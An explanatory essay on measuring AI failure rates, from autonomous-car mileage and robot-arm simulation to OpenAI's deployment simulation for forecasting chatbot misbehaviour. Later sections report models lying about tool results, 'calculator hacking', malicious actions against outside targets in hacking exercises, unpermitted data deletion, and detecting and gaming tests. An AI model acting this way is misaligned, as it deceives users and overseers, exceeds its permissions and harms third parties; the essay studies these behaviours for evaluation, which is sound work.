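Estimating the rate of a more frequent event takes fewer miles of driving. In an online discussion of the report, one engineer read its graph as showing that comparing crash rates would take a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A million miles on dry motorways would not show how the cars perform in a snowy city. Mileage tests therefore also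 depend on driving conditions occurring at the correct frequencies, even though nobody has to write those frequencies down.

A reply to Kalra and Paddock in the discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that they treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Developers already have evidence from design reviews, simulations and track tests before a car reaches the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to that evidence. The objection is fair, but the reply concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. If the earlier evidence came from a simulator without ambulances, a few million uneventful miles may show little about how the car responds to them.

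### Making rare events frequent

Importance sampling reduces the number of test episodes by making rare events common and then correcting for it. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in deployment and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The tester draws *n* situations from *q* and gives each failure a weight of *p*/*q*:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all failed episodes

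Suppose a tester gives the kitchen robot 400 episodes, half of them double conflicts. Each double conflict has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, and every other episode has a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. Typically, the robot fails 190 of the double conflicts and two of the other episodes, so the estimated failure rate is (190 × 0.01 + 2 × 1.99)/400 = 1.47%, which is the true value. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 48%.

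This design improves precision only for the failures it makes more frequent. For failures in double conflicts, it is as precise as a random test about 190 times as long. For the robot's overall failure rate, it is slightly less precise than 400 random episodes, because two-thirds of the robot's failures in deployment are ordinary ones and the test contains only half as many chances to observe them. Importance sampling is much more useful in driving, where uneventful miles contribute almost nothing to the crash rate.

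Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car under test to create dangerous situations more often than real drivers do. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, the team removed long stretches of normal driving from the training data and kept moments such as another driver running a red light.

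A drive consists of many decisions, so its weight is the product of the ratios for each decision. If a driver would normally have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at some moment, and the test raises this to 1 in 10, the ratio is 1/1,000. If a crash requires two such manoeuvres, the weight is one millionth. When a test changes the probability of hundreds of decisions, the weights vary so widely that a few drives can dominate the estimate. Leaving traffic unchanged except at a few dangerous moments avoids this, because all the other ratios equal 1.

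A poster co-written by Liu, one of the researchers, puts the efficiency gain at 1,000 to 100,000 times. The team also tested a physical car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with virtual traffic. This tests the car's real brakes and steering without putting other drivers at risk.

Feng and colleagues describe the method as unbiased, meaning that the estimate would be correct on average over many repetitions of the test. But it is unbiased only relative to the traffic model that supplies *p*. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be half the true rate. And if the model contains no trucks towed backwards at an angle, reweighting cannot add them. Importance sampling greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, but the estimate still depends on coverage, frequencies and realism.

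### Rules that combine scenarios, road tests and monitoring

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved rules for automated driving that require simulation, track tests and road trials, followed by continuous monitoring once the cars are in use, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their virtual test tools are credible and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human.

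Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One is a UN Regulation that binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members and Japan. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt as national law. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the binding version, Regulation 185, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object.

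The rules leave manufacturers considerable freedom in how they demonstrate safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template set no single performance figure. Instead, manufacturers write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Japan's representative said that both drafts relied more on the safety case, management systems and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs.

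Regulators will audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Regulation 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires manufacturers to explain the methods, metrics and targets they use to judge coverage. Assessors consider the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also claims that miles driven are not evidence. This goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which include real-world tests among the three sources of evidence.

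A manufacturer could test a car in every foreseeable situation and still not know its crash rate, because the tests don't measure how often each situation occurs. Monitoring after launch can measure those frequencies and may reveal situations that nobody foresaw. It can also show whether the car's presence has changed how other people drive. But this evidence comes only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

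Authorities can also run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's results. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), assessors may choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case. This is a good way to check those claims, but assessors who use only these sources may overlook the same situations as the manufacturer.

### Changing one condition at a time on a robot arm

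Robot manipulation allows a more direct check because researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a physical arm. They largely agree on which conditions to vary. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) lists the position and number of objects, surface textures, lighting and camera position. *RoboSnap* (2026) applies six changes to a physical setup, one at a time: moving the object by about 10 centimetres, adding clutter, turning off the room light, covering the table with a cloth, moving the camera, and starting the arm in a different pose.

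Several studies suggest that lighting matters little. In the physical tests of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), extra objects on the table reduced success most and lighting least. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes even when the light's intensity varied by a factor of 500. They were much more sensitive to the position of the robot's wrist camera, which was nearly always close to its usual place in successful episodes.

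However, a change in the room's lighting may barely change the images a policy receives. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a physical arm, in 80 episodes, at normal light and at about one eleventh of it. The cameras adjusted, so their images were barely darker in the dim light. The test therefore revealed more about how the cameras handle dim light than about whether the policies depend on brightness, and a robot whose cameras did not adjust might have done much worse. Anyone testing whether a policy depends on brightness should record the brightness of both the room and the images.

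Comparisons between conditions also depend on how large each change is. Adding ten objects to a table would probably cause more failures than adding two, and there is no common unit for comparing clutter with a camera moved by five centimetres. To estimate a failure rate, testers should use changes as large as those found in real homes, and test them in combination as well as singly.

### Agreement on ranking and agreement on failure rates

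Hickok built a detailed simulation of a real robot arm and its surroundings, then tested five systems on the same 45 arrangements of objects in the simulation and on the real arm. Four were vision-language-action models that had learned the tasks only from simulated demonstrations. The fifth was the code-writing agent, which used the language model GPT-6.1 Sol and left grasping to Galaxea 0.5, one of the four.

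| System | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the physical arm (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, so a developer would have chosen the same one from either. But the failure rates are very different. The best system failed in 16% of simulated episodes and 36% of physical ones. No single correction to the simulated rates would work for every system, because the simulation overestimated success by 9 percentage points for one system and 31 for two others. Part of the difference arose because the real bin into which the arm had to drop objects was much lighter and easier to knock over than the simulated one. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine physical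 ones.

Researchers usually report agreement with measures that ignore these errors, including the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the rank (Spearman) correlation. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation, is based on the pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that it is calculated by taking, for each policy, the largest real-world difference in success among its wrongly ordered pairs, or zero if there are none, and then averaging over the policies.

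Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of physical episodes, and a simulator halves these scores to 40%, 30% and 20%. Both correlations are 1 and the rank violation is 0, which are perfect scores, but the best policy's simulated failure rate is 60% and its real rate is 20%. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also defines a mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success. In Hickok's comparison, this error is 47/225, or about 21 percentage points.

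Simulated success rates can be lower than real ones, so Hickok's advice to treat them as an upper bound may be reasonable for his setup but is not a general rule. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation reconstructed from real scenes ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, but its success rates were 7 to 14 points below the real ones, except in one case where they matched. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports close agreement between simulated and real rates, as well as a correlation of 0.91. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), whose simulator is a learned model, acknowledges a bias in the rates and argues that the simulator is still useful for comparing policies that differ substantially. A developer needs some physical tests to know whether a simulator's success rates are too high or too low.

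Even agreement on ranking may hold for one kind of change and fail for another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 episodes on a physical robot. The researchers ranked five policies separately under changes to the scene's appearance, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions and the objects themselves. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking and the physical one:

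| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the physical tests when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the physical one when the appearance changed. With five policies and only five physical attempts per task and type of change, a few lucky episodes could alter these correlations considerably. Still, validating VLA-Arena on wording changes alone would not have justified trusting it on appearance changes.

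The study also compares how harmful the changes are, scaling each policy's results so that the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. On the physical robot, new objects averaged 1.00, layout 0.68, wording 0.24 and appearance 0.01. REALM reproduced this order, whereas in VLA-Arena, layout was the most harmful. This comparison helps developers decide which weaknesses to work on first, but the scaling removes the success rates. A policy that succeeds in 90%, 80% and 70% of episodes under three changes gets the same scores as one that succeeds in 30%, 20% and 10%.

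Training the policies on ten simulator demonstrations per task improved REALM's agreement with the physical robot, both on ranking and on which changes were harmful. With twenty demonstrations, agreement on which changes were harmful fell below its level before the training. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to the simulator and become less sensitive to changes such as new wording. A simulator that predicts well for one version of a policy may therefore predict poorly after the policy is trained further.

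Developers can correct a simulator's failure rates by running some of the same episodes on a physical robot and subtracting the average difference. How much this helps depends on how well the individual results match. In Hickok's comparison, 57 of the 225 paired episodes succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only on the physical arm. If the episodes were independent, the average difference would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for the success rate measured on the physical arm alone. Even with unlimited simulated episodes, the corrected estimate of that success rate would have been no more precise than the estimate from the 225 physical episodes.

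## Comparing pre-release tests with deployed language models

Hickok could check his simulator against 225 episodes on a physical arm. A company that runs a popular chatbot can make a much larger comparison by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave and then measuring how often it does so after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison at OpenAI for three models behind ChatGPT (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

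### How deployment simulation works

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader (here GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions) label each reply for every listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
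5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Because the conversations are a random sample, each kind of situation appears about as often as users bring it up, so the method doesn't need a list of cells or a separate estimate of their frequencies. It assumes that people will talk to the new model much as they talked to the old one, and that the model works under the same conditions in the simulation as in real use.

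The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or misreporting what a tool returned. The sample left out business customers, programmers who reach the models through other software, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

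The same grader produced the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all deceptive replies, it will do so both before and after release, and the forecast can still look perfect. So the comparison tests how well the simulation predicts the grader's later results, which may differ from the true rates.

### Forecasting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used. It consists of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the 20 categories. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor did, the test predicts that misbehaviour will rise after release.

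In 13 comparisons between successive models, the failure rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where every model had a test failure rate of 0%, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change. This is a weakness, because the rate in use changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. In the ten comparisons where both methods predicted a change, the gap was much smaller, with the simulation right in nine and Challenging Prompts in seven.

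For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. Only four of the 13 large changes come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the outcome. The other nine come from retrospective studies of earlier releases.

### Forecasting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and actual rates across all 20 categories and three releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

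The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that distinguishes common kinds from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that each rate is unchanged from GPT-5.2.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

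| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### The preregistered tests

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers registered the hypotheses they would test and the way they would score each forecast. If a forecast gives a behaviour probability *p*, and the grader finds it in *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

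−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*

A lower score is better, because it means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising.

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would outperform the assumption of unchanged rates. The data did not support this (p = 0.6567). The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its average would have been better if the fabricated facts category, where it forecast a large drop that did not happen, had been excluded.

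Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, that assumption is by definition wrong by at least this factor in all 11 categories, and a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat Challenging Prompts. To turn failure rates on the prompts into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation scored better in six of nine categories. To test whether this could be chance, they reversed the sign of the difference between the two methods in each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of categories. In 24 of them, the average difference favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did,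 so p = 24/512 = 0.0469.

That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the outcome. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts they made before release and 0.006 with the improved ones. But they then found an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it made that method stronger. Because they had seen the outcome by then, they do not present the final result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

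### Calculator hacking

OpenAI uses the term "calculator hacking" for a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. When researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour found the habit, so OpenAI could have used this method to catch it before release.

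For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. To find the cause, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations with users. The model and conversations were the same, so any differences between the new replies and the original ones had to come from the conditions of the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Changes in what users talked about mattered less and would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5 on their own.

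The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. In terms of the kitchen robot example, the frequencies were roughly right, but the test conditions weren't similar enough to real use.

GPT-5.4's release revealed no further new kind of misbehaviour. A habit that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would be expected to appear about 20 times in the sample of 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But this calculation assumes that the automated search never misses a habit that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

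### What this means for scenario sets

These results do not show that scenario sets fail, because Challenging Prompts is a collection of hard cases without cells. Nobody varied one feature of a prompt while keeping the rest the same, or weighted the results by how often each kind of prompt occurs. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the challenging prompts for that category, almost 150 times its rate in real use.

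OpenAI's choice of prompts also limits what the tests can detect. Prompts that older models failed are well suited to checking whether those failures persist, but they may include few that only the new model fails. A scenario set built from features of the training data would not have this limitation. The study didn't include one, so whether it would forecast real rates any better is an open question.

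Most of the 20 categories also describe what is wrong with a reply, not what caused it. Some of the harassment may have come from a shortcut, but the study didn't test for one. Calculator hacking most resembles a shortcut, since it is similar to the needless searches that Yang and colleagues induced with a cue, but no experiment in the study shows which features of a question trigger it.

The simulation still averages over random episodes, so it can miss rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit at failures that occur once in 200,000 messages and still uses its stress tests for rarer ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as engineers do in automated driving.

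OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from both kinds of test for one model. OpenAI simulated its own programmers' use of Astra on 54,218 past tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged none as part of a wider harmful plan.

The UK government's AI Security Institute instead placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Changing only this feature showed that the behaviour depended heavily on whether the instructions ruled out internet use. A simulation based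 on ordinary programming tasks could easily miss this, because few such tasks would put the model in that position. However, the institute's figures do not measure how often the situation arises in real use.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation so far. A programming agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other computers, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Testers often cannot recreate that state exactly, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

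Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and network services that it could read but not change.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, GPT-5.4, the real and simulated continuations of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so the result may be partly specific to that judge. In later tests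 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42% for two newer models.

A convincing simulation can still give the wrong failure rates, for instance if the simulated tools are slightly more reliable than the real ones. Comparing the rates of misbehaviour in simulation and in real use is a more direct check. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the simulated rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

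OpenAI has since used the method to forecast that seriously unwanted actions in programming tasks would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, OpenAI found increases of similar size. This supports the forecast, although some of the tasks in the simulation came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

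### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness occurs when a model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use in three ways. First, they gave each conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of every kind of constructed test. The constructed tests were usually recognisable by their format, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users who were trying out the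 model.

The other two measures rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it replies. In 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of constructed alignment tests, the model wrote that someone was testing its alignment. It reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of alignment tests. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

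The first measure shows only what a model can recognise when asked. The other two come closer to measuring what it notices unprompted, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down.

Whether a conversation looks like a test is another feature that may influence a model's behaviour. If a model behaves well only in conversations that look like tests, and every scenario looks like one, the model will pass every scenario. To detect this, testers would need counterfactual pairs, in which the same request appears once in its usual test format and once in an ordinary conversation.

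Later measurements of simulated conversations were less reassuring. In simulated programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% error rate on Astra's runs more informative. But the judge was a different model comparing two runs side by side, so its error rate doesn't show what Astra itself noticed. OpenAI also reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated traffic. When it excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for Astra's better result, though Astra may have recognised some tests without mentioning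 it.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only developers have access to their users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method with public data. They repeated it with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. They took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply.

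Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, slightly better than chance. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

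Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Tests built from WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use, even though the original conversations predate that behavior. But errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most tied to agents and tools as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they offer little evidence about long tasks.

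Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that both methods covered, their ranking agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.973) with that of Anthropic's Petri tool, which tests models in invented high-stakes situations. They suggest that common faults such as overconfidence may drive both rankings, so the agreement does not necessarily mean that ordinary conversations can predict behaviour in extreme ones. The results also followed a similar trend over time, so a general difference between older and newer models could account for much of the agreement.

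Outsiders can run the simulation with WildChat, but they can't check its forecasts without the real rates. In both studies, OpenAI's researchers supplied the forecasts and the real rates used to check them.

### Invented software packages

A study of programming errors shows how much a failure rate can depend on the source of the prompts. Programmers often use packages, ready-made software that they download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can then register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

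Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each. Half were real questions from Stack Overflow and half were written by a language model, with two sets of each kind. Churilov checked the packages named in the answers against the live package registries and found that the models had invented 2.3% and 3.1% of them for the two sets of real questions, and 4.8% and 5.4% for the two model-written sets. Every model had a higher rate of invented packages on the model-written questions.

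The models' ranking also depended on whether the questions were real or synthetic. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of the five on both sets of real questions (1.5% and 1.8%), but it tied for the highest rate on one synthetic set (5.4%) and had the highest on the other (6.3%). It declined to answer or gave no usable code for nearly a third of all questions, so the ones it did answer may not be typical. Still, the kind of question used in a test could change which model someone chooses.

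The comparison doesn't support Churilov's conclusion that rates measured on the real Stack Overflow questions alone are lower bounds on rates in deployment. It shows only that models made more errors on one set of prompts than on another. The rates would be lower bounds only if models made errors at least as often on everyday requests as on Stack Overflow questions. People tend to post there when they are stuck, so everyday requests may well be easier. Suppose that 60% of the packages named in real use come from routine requests, where models invent 1% of the names, and the rest come from questions like those on Stack Overflow, where they invent 3%. The overall rate would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%, which is below the supposed lower bound of 3%.

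Some of the study's limitations favour Churilov's reading. The models may have seen these questions in training, which would make them look better than they are on new ones, and the study missed some of the ways code can request a package. Other limitations count against his reading. The study didn't test agents that can look up packages before recommending them, and such agents might invent hardly any. To settle the matter, someone would need to apply the same check to a random sample of real programming requests, as Williams and colleagues did for other kinds of misbehaviour.

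### Finding failures in real conversations

After release, developers can also look for failures that no test anticipated. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, then assess whether the chatbot had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.

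In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. The model assumed whole rows, and the user reported losing all their data. A tester could turn this into two scenarios, one with a clear request and one with an ambiguous one, and check whether the model asks before it deletes anything.

The search is more likely to find failures that upset people, so it doesn't show how often each kind occurs. It can miss false answers that users believe, because those users have no reason to be annoyed, although the models did find some faults that users seemed not to have noticed.
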